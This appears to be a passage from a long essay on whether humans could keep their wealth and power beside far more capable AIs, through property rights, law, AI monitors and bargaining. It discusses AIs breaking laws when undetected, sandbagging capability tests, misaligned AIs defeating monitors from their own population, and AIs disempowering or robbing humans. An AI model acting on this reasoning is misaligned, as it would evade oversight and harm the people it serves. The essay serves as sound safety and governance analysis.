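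The number of AIs depends on how copies are counted. Yudkowsky and Soares treat all copies that work towards the same end as parts of one AI. If a few companies trained the leading models and everyone else ran copies, a world with a billion AI systems might contain only a handful of independent parties. They think it plausible that a breakthrough will give one AI a decisive lead, but they don't claim that one will certainly dominate.

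Assadi thinks this would most likely require a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable by improving its own software, without any new chips. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is one half, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing.

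Assadi considers the available estimates of r extremely noisy. Research on soybean yields gives a value below 1, while estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 for AI at about 50%, but argues that recent progress also relied on more chips and more outside data. In a software explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce their own data, which they could do for chess but not for geography. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

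That estimate looks too low in late 2026. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it judged that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research by July.

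Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

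None of this measures r directly. Anthropic's chip supply was not fixed, so the findings don't test Assadi's claim that progress would stall without new chips. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. But Assadi's low figure relied on research becoming harder faster than AI could speed it up. METR looked for signs of this and found no strong ones.

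His other reason to expect a gradual rise was that AI's skills are uneven. At the end of 2025 he wrote that the best models beat almost all professional programmers in competitions but could not fully replace even junior developers. He added that they struggled to book flights and had no robot hands to change a light bulb. He inferred that AIs would need people for a long period, rather than overtaking them at a single moment, and would come to rely on the human system of property during that time.

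His remark about programmers may already be out of date, because Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. His wider claim about uneven skills is better supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the speed-up was mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically, and might not extend to other work.

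But uneven skills do not guarantee a slow transition. Programming is also the skill that AI research needs most, so AI could speed up that research while it was still bad at other things, and then use the results to get better at them. Humans and AI would need each other for a long time only if AI took a long time to gain the skills it lacked.

A rapid rise in AI capability would not necessarily leave a single AI in charge. Filan asked about twenty AIs that all advanced quickly together, and about one AI that slowly became far more capable than the others. Assadi thought both cases would be worse than many AIs advancing gradually, but less bad than one AI advancing quickly. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if people gave AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk came from the possibility that one AI, or a well-coordinated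 society of them, would no longer depend on anyone else.

A rapid rise in AI capability would also leave less time for AIs to become owners. AI systems are still legally property, so they have no wealth to lose by robbing humans. Assadi doesn't think today's models should have property rights, because they lack lasting goals. Humans will get the protection he describes only if later models acquire lasting goals, legal rights and substantial property before they become strong enough to take what humans own.

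## Who makes and enforces the law when AI is stronger

Assadi's human and AI owners all rely on the law staying in force and continuing to cover humans. People currently write that law, judge cases and staff the police. If AIs become the most powerful of those subject to it, the law could stop serving humans even though everyone obeys it, or AIs could ignore a law that still serves humans on paper.

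### Why AIs might accept human law

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks that once AIs outcompete people economically, people's whole stake in the future will depend on laws, contracts and property rights. Shares in a booming stock market are worth nothing if AIs don't recognise them, and the same is true of a government's promise to tax AIs and pay everyone an income.

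Patel expects AIs to accept such taxes for the same reason workers accept paying for pensioners. By his estimate, Americans with six-figure salaries give about 20% of their income to old people. Few would choose to give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but becoming an outlaw or emigrating would leave them worse off. A 99% tax or a ban on working might make them leave, so Patel warns against treating AIs that way. He thinks AIs could in theory build their own civilisation in the desert, but would grow faster by leasing factories and buying power from humans, so AIs that stayed would outcompete those that left.

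Suppose an AI company can produce 100 a year inside the human economy and 50 on its own. It will accept any tax below 50, because it still keeps more than it could produce alone. Once it can produce 90 on its own, it will leave rather than pay more than 10. So Patel's argument depends on how much AIs would lose by leaving, which could be a lot even if they were far more intelligent than people.

Workers who dislike paying for pensions can also vote for a government that will cut pensions. AIs with enough political influence could likewise stay in the human economy and get the law changed. Patel takes comfort from how well American institutions have adapted. The US government still governs Apple, even though lawmakers in 1780 did not foresee multinational companies.

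Jan Kulveit replied that this example proves little, because labour's share of the economy has barely changed in more than a century and the government needed people as its power base throughout that time. He thinks a state will keep sharing out AI-generated wealth only if humans keep great influence over the state, and he knows of few if any groups that kept political power after losing all their economic power. He mentions the European aristocracy as a comparison.

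Pensioners still have political influence although they no longer work, but the state depends on their children's labour. If no human worked, pensioners would lose the support that this labour gives them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalises this reply to states, economies and cultures. It argues that states serve people partly because people vote and protest, but perhaps even more because states cannot function without human labour and cooperation. It adds that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

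A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, so it pays for schools and has a reason to listen to them. If most tax came from AI, the government would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue. These states can ignore their citizens more easily and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

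Governments need people to use force on their behalf. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both dangers, and better surveillance could let the government stop a protest before it grew. Courts also depend on people, because officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. If AIs drafted the laws and decided the cases, people might need an AI to find out what their rights were.

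None of this requires an AI to rebel. A government might automate its army because its rivals are doing so, and might automate its civil service because machines cost less and don't take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up prosperous but unable to influence anything that matters or, in the worst case, too poor to buy food.

Taxing AI and giving everyone an income would help make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would make people more dependent on the state just as the state became less dependent on them. A government paying Patel's pension could then cut it without losing anything it needed.

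This argument applies even with hardly any capability gap. A government can stop depending on human soldiers once machines fight about as well and cost less, even if no machine is a better strategist than a good general. The danger comes from replacing people, so keeping AI close to human ability would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

The evidence from rentier states is suggestive, but those governments still need human soldiers and officials. It also doesn't show that existing institutions are always destroyed when a government depends less on its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. A democracy that automated its economy might also keep its habits for a long time, but Norway is an imperfect precedent because its government has always needed its citizens.

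*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People start with control of budgets, courts and armies, and could use it to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against an interruption. But they do not show that this pressure would defeat voters, who would still have most of their leverage if they acted early.

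Barnett thinks law can protect people from a much stronger party because it already does. The rest of society could easily kill any one person or take everything they own, but people don't live in fear of this because society upholds laws against murder and theft and gives them a fair hearing in court. Barnett expects similar laws to protect humans from AIs that are collectively far stronger.

Barnett is right that law often protects people from overwhelming power. But the people who could rob the woman in his comparison rely on the same laws for their own protection. His comparison therefore works only if AIs cannot easily separate their own legal protection from that of humans, which Hanson and Assadi try to establish.

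Even lawmakers who wanted to protect humans could struggle to keep up. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. It also notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to AI.

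Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, as Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Laws against price-fixing, however, mostly apply to agreements. Trivedi and colleagues add that developers can change an AI system within days, while new legislation can take years.

### Whether law works without conscience

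Good laws help humans only if AIs obey them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that AIs without legal rights have a reason to deceive people, because they have no lawful way to pursue their goals. If a paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability could own property and trade, it would do better by buying paperclips than by stealing them, because stealing would risk prison or deactivation.

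In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI will get more paperclips if it can own property, but still more if it can also break the law unnoticed. Whatever the law forbids, he argued, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for a way to do it secretly or to get the law changed.

Byrnes imagines an AI that could double its wealth through a secret crime, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost all its wealth when caught, the crime would leave it with 1.2 times its present wealth on average (0.6 × 2). A court cannot take more than everything the AI owns, so fines would deter it only if the chance of getting caught were at least 50%. Deleting the AI would be a heavier penalty only if it cared about surviving or had no copies to carry on its work.

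Human criminals can make the same calculation, but most people don't steal even when they could get away with it. According to Byrnes, this is because they never seriously consider stealing. Nearly everyone wants the people they respect to think well of them, and he thinks evolution built this desire into the brain. People experience this desire as a sense of what is right, and they will punish those who break a norm even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

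He estimates that about 1% of people are sociopaths, who lack this motive. A society can cope with that many because almost none of its police officers, judges, soldiers and tax officials are sociopaths. If 99% of people were, he argues, people would have to worry constantly about who could get at the weapons and the money, and they would have to suspect the enforcers too.

Barnett thinks Byrnes overstates the role of biology. Societies adopted property rights and contract law because they worked, and people came to feel that breaking them was wrong only later. Cheating spreads when it benefits the cheater, as it did in schools after ChatGPT appeared, and institutions then have to change the rules so that people are better off being honest again. Barnett expects AIs that face similar problems to arrive at similar norms.

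Another participant, aogara, cited companies and states as evidence, because institutions often steer them towards useful behaviour even though they pursue their own interests more ruthlessly than most individuals do. Byrnes answered that companies also capture their regulators and hide the harm their products do, and that states still go to war. Companies and states are also run by humans, who need breathable air. AIs might not need it, and many copies with the same goals could act together more easily than the staff of any company.

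Barnett and Byrnes are partly explaining different things, since Barnett explains why a norm spreads and Byrnes explains why people follow it even when they would gain by breaking it. An AI that followed rules only because doing so usually benefited it would break them when it stood to gain, and it would find more such chances the better it was at planning and concealment. Barnett's paperclip maximizer obeys because it might get caught, so his argument works only if the police are not too far behind it in reasoning ability.

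Tax collection fits Byrnes's account better. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Levi for the claim that states collect taxes mostly through voluntary compliance rather than constant coercion. But voluntary compliance doesn't have to come from an inborn motive. Trivedi and colleagues argue that legal systems work as long as people see their procedures as legitimate, and that people resist or evade those systems once they no longer see them that way. Nobody knows whether AIs would respond to legitimacy this way, or whether developers could train them to.

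### Building obedience in

Developers could try to give AIs the motive that Byrnes thinks they will lack. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey the people they work for only within the law. Developers would give the agents a strong motivation to obey the law, so that the expected penalty would not be their only reason to refuse illegal orders.

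The law would impose duties directly on the agents, about as broad as those of people. Earlier proposals mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant law, notice when it changed and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

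They worry most about governments. An official who receives an illegal order can refuse it, but agents trained only to be loyal, which they call "AI henchmen", would carry it out. Suing the government afterwards offers weak protection, because legal immunity often shields officials and the state. Law-following agents would therefore replace one of the safeguards that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing, the official or soldier who refuses an order.

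*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits a crime on the employer's orders is still responsible for it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law was built on this assumption, which stops employers from profiting from their agents' wrongdoing while others bear the harm.

Law-following AI is a form of alignment, and O'Keefe and colleagues present it as one. Mohseni uses the same point to argue against the idea that law can replace alignment. He argues that if laws still bind AIs after humans have lost their leverage, either another AI is enforcing them or the AIs have a built-in constraint. In the first case humans depend on how much the enforcer cares about them, and the second is already a kind of alignment.

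Byrnes adds that if developers could make an AI truly want not to steal or pollute, they could just as well make it want not to own property. Both would take the same technical skill, but developers would still have to choose what to aim for, and law has some advantages as a target. It is public, courts have applied it to many disputed cases, and in a democracy people can change it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it a more legitimate target than values chosen by a company.

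An AI aligned only to the law would be only as good for humans as the law itself. It could lawfully lobby to weaken people's property rights and then faithfully enforce the new rules. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore offer an answer to Byrnes's worry about enforcement, but only a partial answer to Kulveit's worry about who makes the law.

AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, but an instruction doesn't guarantee obedience. Mohseni points out that researchers have seen AI systems act as if they had goals their developers did not intend, and that researchers can get language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. Neither finding concerns obedience to laws. But a model that can hide its abilities in a test might also behave better in a test than in use, so developers could not rely on testing alone to tell whether an agent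 had learned to obey the law.

### AIs policing AIs

If people can't monitor AIs, other AIs might be able to. Mohseni models a population in which AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some of their resources to humans and misaligned variants leave none, so misaligned variants have an advantage unless something takes resources away from them.

Monitors penalize misaligned AI variants by removing some of their resources. The expected sanction is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources removed. Mohseni also counts it as a sanction when a developer retires a misaligned system or its customers leave. Misaligned variants can spread from small numbers if the expected sanction is less than the share that aligned variants leave to humans.

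Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10% of their resources, and monitors catch half of all misaligned variants and take everything they have. Aligned variants then keep 90% of their resources, while misaligned ones keep 50% on average, so misaligned variants die out.

This changes if the monitors come from the same population, because Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors don't catch anyone. The expected sanction then falls as misaligned variants become more common:

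| Misaligned share of AIs | Expected sanction | A misaligned variant keeps | An aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

At 80%, the two kinds do equally well. Below that point misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over. The general formula is

tipping point = 1 − x / s

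where x is the share that aligned variants leave to humans and s is the expected sanction when every monitor is aligned. Here it gives 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8.

The 80% tipping point falls quickly if either number changes. If aligned variants left humans 0.4 of their resources instead of 0.1, they would be at a greater disadvantage, and misaligned variants would take over once they passed 20%. If the expected sanction were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the tipping point would be 50%. With a sanction of 0.1 or below, monitoring would give no protection. Mohseni suggests that detection may become harder as AIs become more capable, so the gap in reasoning between monitors and the AIs they watch matters a great deal in his model.

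A population could also pass the tipping point suddenly. Mohseni's variants spread gradually, but a company can replace the model behind millions of agents in one update. If most agents and monitors ran on the new model and it had a hidden flaw, the misaligned share could go from almost nothing to 90% in a day. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. That should help most if those monitors come from a different developer and have different weaknesses.

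The model assumes that variants spread by keeping more resources. Developers now decide which systems to copy, and they could favour ones that behave well. Mohseni compares this to breeding domestic animals. But companies also want systems that make money, and competition could push them towards less scrupulous ones if those earn more.

A few well-aligned AIs would not make up for less aligned ones. When several AIs all care about humans to some degree, each can give humans less if another gives more, and those that give less grow faster. In Mohseni's model, if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to a level that leaves humans no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off.

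### An authority that people cannot check

AIs that policed other AIs would also have authority over humans, since they would decide whose property claims to enforce. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could keep such an authority in check. He imagines a single superintelligent system with a limited role in government, which humans can in principle override and must periodically reauthorise. He assumes it at least tries to do its job. He applies a six-part test to it, after trying each part on an existing institution:

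| Part of the test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept its reasons? | A secret risk score in US sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others question and punish it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
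| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

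Existing institutions have problems too, but one safeguard can often make up for a weakness in another. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question its governor and appoint a different one. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up his powers after sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost thinks the office worked because dictators were only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, belonged to the same society and would have suffered for refusing to step down.

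He argues that several safeguards would fail together under a superintelligence, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require people to judge its work independently. Legislators can check an inflation figure, but they might not be able to tell whether a superintelligence had caused an improvement or had only influenced the statistics they used to judge it.

Rost's test comes from democratic theory, so it partly builds in the result that an authority nobody can understand will fail. He answers that the test still distinguishes between existing institutions, and that making the assumption explicit is useful. The test is also stricter than peaceful coexistence requires. People could live safely and own property under an authority whose reasoning they could not follow, even though they would have lost political control. To protect themselves from a bad enforcer, they would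 mainly need accountability and corrigibility. Rost thinks technical progress might provide both, though he doubts that accountability is a purely technical problem.

He also suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals could check one another, which would avoid relying on a single enforcer. But this would work only while enough of the systems were honest, as in Mohseni's model. Humans would have to establish that before handing over enforcement, while they could still test the systems themselves. Afterwards, most of what humans knew about the systems would come from the systems' own reports.

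## Bargaining power: dependence matters more than capability itself

Thompson's ruler spares people because it can tax their work, and Patel's AI companies pay taxes because they would produce less outside the human economy. In both cases, humans are protected because the AI would lose something without them. Mohseni's bargaining model separates this dependence from the AI's capability. His main result is that exchange can keep humans as well off as they were before AI only while AI depends on them enough, and that making the AI more capable does not by itself change how much dependence is enough.

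### How a deal that suits both sides can leave one worse off

Mohseni starts from the theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash developed in the early 1950s. Two parties can both gain by agreeing, but they have to divide the gain. What each party gets if talks fail is called its disagreement point. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If they are dividing money and each values every unit equally, each gets its disagreement point plus half of what the agreement adds. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived his solution both from general properties that a solution should have and from a model of the negotiation.

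In the earlier case, humans had an income of 100 before AI and would keep only 60 without a deal. If the AI would produce 880 alone and the two sides could produce 1,000 together, a deal adds 60. Splitting that gain equally gives humans 90 and the AI 910. The deal is peaceful and wastes nothing, but it leaves humans with 10 less than they had before AI existed. If they could have kept their 100 without a deal, a deal would have added only 20, and they would have ended up with 110.

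Nash (1953) extended the theory to parties that can threaten each other. The disagreement point then depends on what each party can do to the other, as well as on what each would have alone. Later versions of the theory also allow an uneven split when one side is more patient, acts faster or can commit itself more firmly. If the AI had 90% of the bargaining power in the example, humans would get 66.

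People in bargaining experiments don't reliably follow Nash's solution. But Mohseni's central result requires only that neither side accepts less than it would get without a deal.

### The quantities in the model

Mohseni imagines a single unit of resources, all of which humans held before AI. Humans and AI now bargain over how much of it humans keep.

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
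| k | Capability | What the AI achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources, when fully productive |
| t | Independence | The fraction of that productivity the AI keeps without human help, from 0 to 1 |
| b | Baseline share | The share of resources that makes humans as well off as before AI |
| m | Maintenance share | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
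| h | Humans' cost of conflict | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| c | AI's cost of conflict | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
| p | AI's bargaining power | How far the AI can push the split in its favour |
| a | Alignment | The weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

The baseline share, b, falls as humans get more out of the resources they hold. If AI gives them crops, medicines and machines that make every acre and kilowatt ten times as useful, a tenth of the resources is worth as much to them as all the resources were before, so b is 0.1.

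### Why capability cancels out

Take an AI that cares nothing for humans (a = 0) and that they cannot hurt (c = 0). Without humans, it could use all the resources, but only at a fraction t of its full productivity, so it would produce k × t. If it leaves humans a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it is fully productive with the rest and produces k × (1 − x). It prefers the deal if

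k(1 − x) > kt

Dividing both sides by k gives

x < 1 − t

The AI will therefore give up at most the fraction of its output that it owes to human help. Humans do better than before AI only if x is greater than b, and their work continues only if x is at least m. A share that satisfies everyone exists only if

t < 1 − (the larger of b and m)

This result does not depend on capability. Suppose b is 0.1 and m is 0.05, so that exchange can suffice until independence reaches 0.9. An AI that produces 1,000 with human help and 800 without it could leave humans 0.15 of the resources and still produce 850, so both sides would gain. The same deal would work for an AI a thousand times as capable, which would produce 850,000 with the deal and 800,000 without it. But if the first AI could produce 950 on its own, it would refuse, because leaving humans even a tenth of the resources would reduce its output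 to 900.

AI can extend this period by making humans more productive, but only up to a point:

| Rise in human productivity | Baseline share (b) | Maintenance share (m) | Exchange can suffice until t reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the last row, humans need only 0.01 to match their old standard of living, but their work would stop if they got less than 0.05.

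Capability cancels out partly because of how Mohseni defines independence. He measures the human contribution as a fraction of the AI's output. If humans instead added a fixed 50 units, an AI that made 50 alone would make 100 with their help, and t would be 0.5. If the AI grew capable enough to make 950 alone, it would make 1,000 with their help, and t would be 0.95. Greater capability would make it more independent even though humans still contributed the same amount.

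If humans run the only mines that supply the AI's copper, and it can produce nothing without copper, then t stays at 0 however capable the AI becomes. So a growing capability gap reduces human leverage if human help is one of many contributions to the AI's output, but not if all of that output requires it.

### What a strong bargainer pays

The two sides may fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both. Mohseni proves that as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get either what they would have without a deal or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is larger. Both amounts can be less than what humans had before AI.

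With human productivity up tenfold and a maintenance share of 0.05, humans would get half of the share they need. Under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, in which each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before, their welfare would be about 62% of its pre-AI level. This assumes that they would be no better off without a deal. Humans can end up in this position even when t is 0 and the AI can make nothing without them, just as a mill owner who cannot run the mill alone may still pay workers very little if they have no other job to take.

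Mohseni also describes a hypothetical transition in which the AI's independence, the AI's bargaining power and the humans' cost of conflict all rise. Human productivity has tripled, so exchange could in principle maintain humans' old standard of living until t reached 0.67. But humans fall below that standard when t is only about 0.34, because the AI has more bargaining power and humans have more to lose if talks fail.

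He then tested 16,384 combinations of values. A mutually beneficial deal was possible without alignment in 62% of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. In a smaller test with equal bargaining power, Nash's solution left both sides better off in 36% of cases, and a rule that equalizes both sides' absolute gains did so in 59%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the parties bargain, but no bargaining rule can get an indifferent AI to give up more than human help is worth to it.

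Up to this point the model is about whether humans prosper, not about whether anyone attacks them.

### Threats that shrink as AI grows

Capability matters directly once humans can hurt the AI. If they can, the AI's output without a deal falls from kt to k(t − c), and the most it will leave them rises to

1 − t + c

Humans now have two kinds of leverage, and they add up. If t is 0.95 and c is 0.08, the AI will leave humans up to 0.13 of the resources (0.05 from 1 − t, plus 0.08 from c). Humans need 0.1, which neither kind of leverage would have secured alone.

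When the AI is fully independent of humans, only the threat of damage protects them, and c has to be larger than b. Suppose humans can destroy 2 units of AI output. If the AI produces 10 units, that is 20% of its output, and it would rather leave humans a 10% share than take the damage. If it produces 100, the same attack destroys only 2%, and it would rather take the damage than give up 10%. The threat stops protecting humans once output passes 20 units, even though they can still destroy 2.

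A threat to a fixed fraction of output would not weaken in this way. Salib and Goldstein's proposed system for crippling chip production might pose such a threat. If it could disable half of all chips, and output were proportional to the number of working chips, the AI would lose half its output whether that was 5 units or 50. But humans would have to keep the system working while the AI tried to disable it or build chips elsewhere, and their chance of doing so depends on the gap in force between them and the AI.

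Mohseni does not call a relationship mutualistic if it rests on threats alone, because the AI would do better without humans. Such a relationship could still be peaceful, like that between hostile nuclear powers, but the AI would always have a reason to disarm the humans.

### Who holds the leverage

The calculation so far treats humanity as one party that can refuse to cooperate. In practice AI would deal with companies, governments and individual workers, many of whom could replace one another.

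Suppose an AI needs copper, and ten identical mining regions could each supply all of it. Each region had an income of 100 before AI and would have 60 without a contract. If one region asks for 100, another will ask for 90, and the bidding continues until the price reaches 60. The winner is no better off than the losers, even if the AI can make nothing without copper. Mohseni uses this result against Smith's argument from comparative advantage. Humans may add value, but they receive it only if they offer something the AI cannot get from other humans.

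This depends on a single region being able to meet the whole demand. If the AI needed copper from all ten regions, none of them could undercut the others, and any one could hold up production. A cartel would have the same effect as long as every member kept to the agreement. Mohseni compares his result with Restrepo's on wages, but Restrepo's economy can use all of its workers, so they earn the value of the computing they save, and competition does not push them down to what they would have without a job.

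Competition among AIs helps humans up to a limit. If several AIs bid for the same human partners, the human share rises towards 1 − t, at which point the winning AI gains nothing from the partnership. If the AI's independence, t, is 0.95, this limit is only 0.05. AIs that are copies of one model might not bid against each other at all.

People who want to keep leverage over AI often propose controlling chips and data centres. Mohseni agrees that this would work, but mainly for whoever holds the controls. In a numerical example, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its pre-AI standard of living without any alignment until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs even when independence is only 0.5. The 0.81 figure has no meaning outside the model's units, but the difference between the two groups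 does. Average living standards could be higher than before AI while most people were worse off.

Much of this contrast comes from Mohseni's assumptions. He gave the majority less bargaining power and assumed that they would lose 80% of their pre-AI welfare in a breakdown, while the elite would lose 20%. With the elite's parameter values, the majority would also need no alignment at that level of independence. So the example doesn't prove that controlling chips must leave most people exposed. A government could hold the controls on everyone's behalf, but people would then depend on that government, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would stay responsive to them once it no longer needed people's labour.

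### Whether independence follows capability

Although Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability, farming shows that capability can grow for a very long time without independence. Better machines have raised farm output enormously over the past thousand years, but they still produce nothing without people. Cotra points out that if nobody could do farm work any more, modern tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle, and people would starve as surely as in the year 1000.

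Cotra defines three milestones for any industry. At adequacy, machines can barely produce something without people. At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. In Mohseni's terms, t rises above 0 at adequacy and is at least 1 at supremacy. Parity doesn't correspond to any particular value of t, because it also depends on how badly people would do without AI.

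She expects AI research to pass all three milestones before AI production does. Production includes chips, the factories that make them and the power plants that run them. If she is right, AI could for a time be far better than any scientist and still depend on miners and electricians.

Independence also depends on what people let AI do. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a fully self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. If people still built and maintained the power plants, AIs that knew how to do the work might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed. Humans could therefore keep t low by reserving some work for themselves. Cotra expects such delays to last no more than a couple of years after AI has the necessary abilities, because every company in the supply chain would gain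 by automating.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He recalls that delivery robots already worked well when he wrote about them six years earlier, yet they still aren't everywhere. Robot hands are clumsy, and robots wear out quickly. Chip factories also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

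Cotra answers that robots lack good brains more than good bodies, that companies will train AIs on the unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's precedents are weak evidence against this, because human engineers developed those robots at human speed. But even with faster research, it would still take time to build factories and find out which parts wear out, so Lee has good reason to expect independence to lag well behind reasoning ability.

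Cotra and Lee agree that there could be a strange intermediate stage in which AI makes all the decisions and directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be feasible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. Either number is a small part of humanity, and almost anyone can follow instructions. By Mohseni's reasoning about competing suppliers, these workers could have very little leverage even though the AI couldn't survive without human labor. People could lose their bargaining power when their skills stop being scarce, long before AI stops needing them.

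Independence might also rise in jumps. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that whether AI can take over a task depends less on how much skill it requires than on how easily someone can measure the result. Pay for hard-to-measure work rises with the rest of the economy, then collapses to the cost of computing once a breakthrough makes the work measurable. If AI still needed humans for only a few such tasks, one breakthrough could raise t from well below Mohseni's limit to well above it.

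An AI's independence also depends on how long it can wait. An AI that would lose most of its output in the first year without people might recover it within ten years. That loss would be serious for an impatient AI but would hardly matter to a very patient one. Thompson hopes that patience will make an AI tax people instead of robbing them, but patience also makes it easier for the AI to do without them.

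### The pre-AI baseline as a measure

Mohseni compares the outcome with life before AI because people who hope for mutual benefit promise that humans will be better off with AI than without it. He does not claim that this is the right standard. Humans can live in peace while poorer than before, so the standard is too strict as a test of peace. It is also too lenient as a test of fairness, because an economy a thousand times richer would pass even if humans had only slightly more than they have today. The comparison also leaves out any progress humans would have made without advanced AI.

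Philosophers have disagreed for decades about where a bargain should start. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects two starting points that others had proposed: the outcome when nobody cooperates, and the threat point. The blog Hands and Cities explains that at the threat point, each side tries to harm the other as much as possible, even if it also harms itself.

Gauthier's rule against profiting from harm already done would forbid an AI from driving humans into poverty and then offering them a deal only slightly better. The pre-AI baseline comes close to Gauthier's starting point, though whether outbidding people for energy counts as taking advantage of them is debatable, since buyers outbid one another every day. But his condition determines which bargain would be fair, and an indifferent AI has no reason to accept that condition. He also argues that cooperation without it tends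 to be unstable and to depend on things like one side's better technology. An unfair bargain may well collapse when the weaker side catches up, but if the AI's lead keeps growing, humans would never catch up.

### A model in which coexistence is stable

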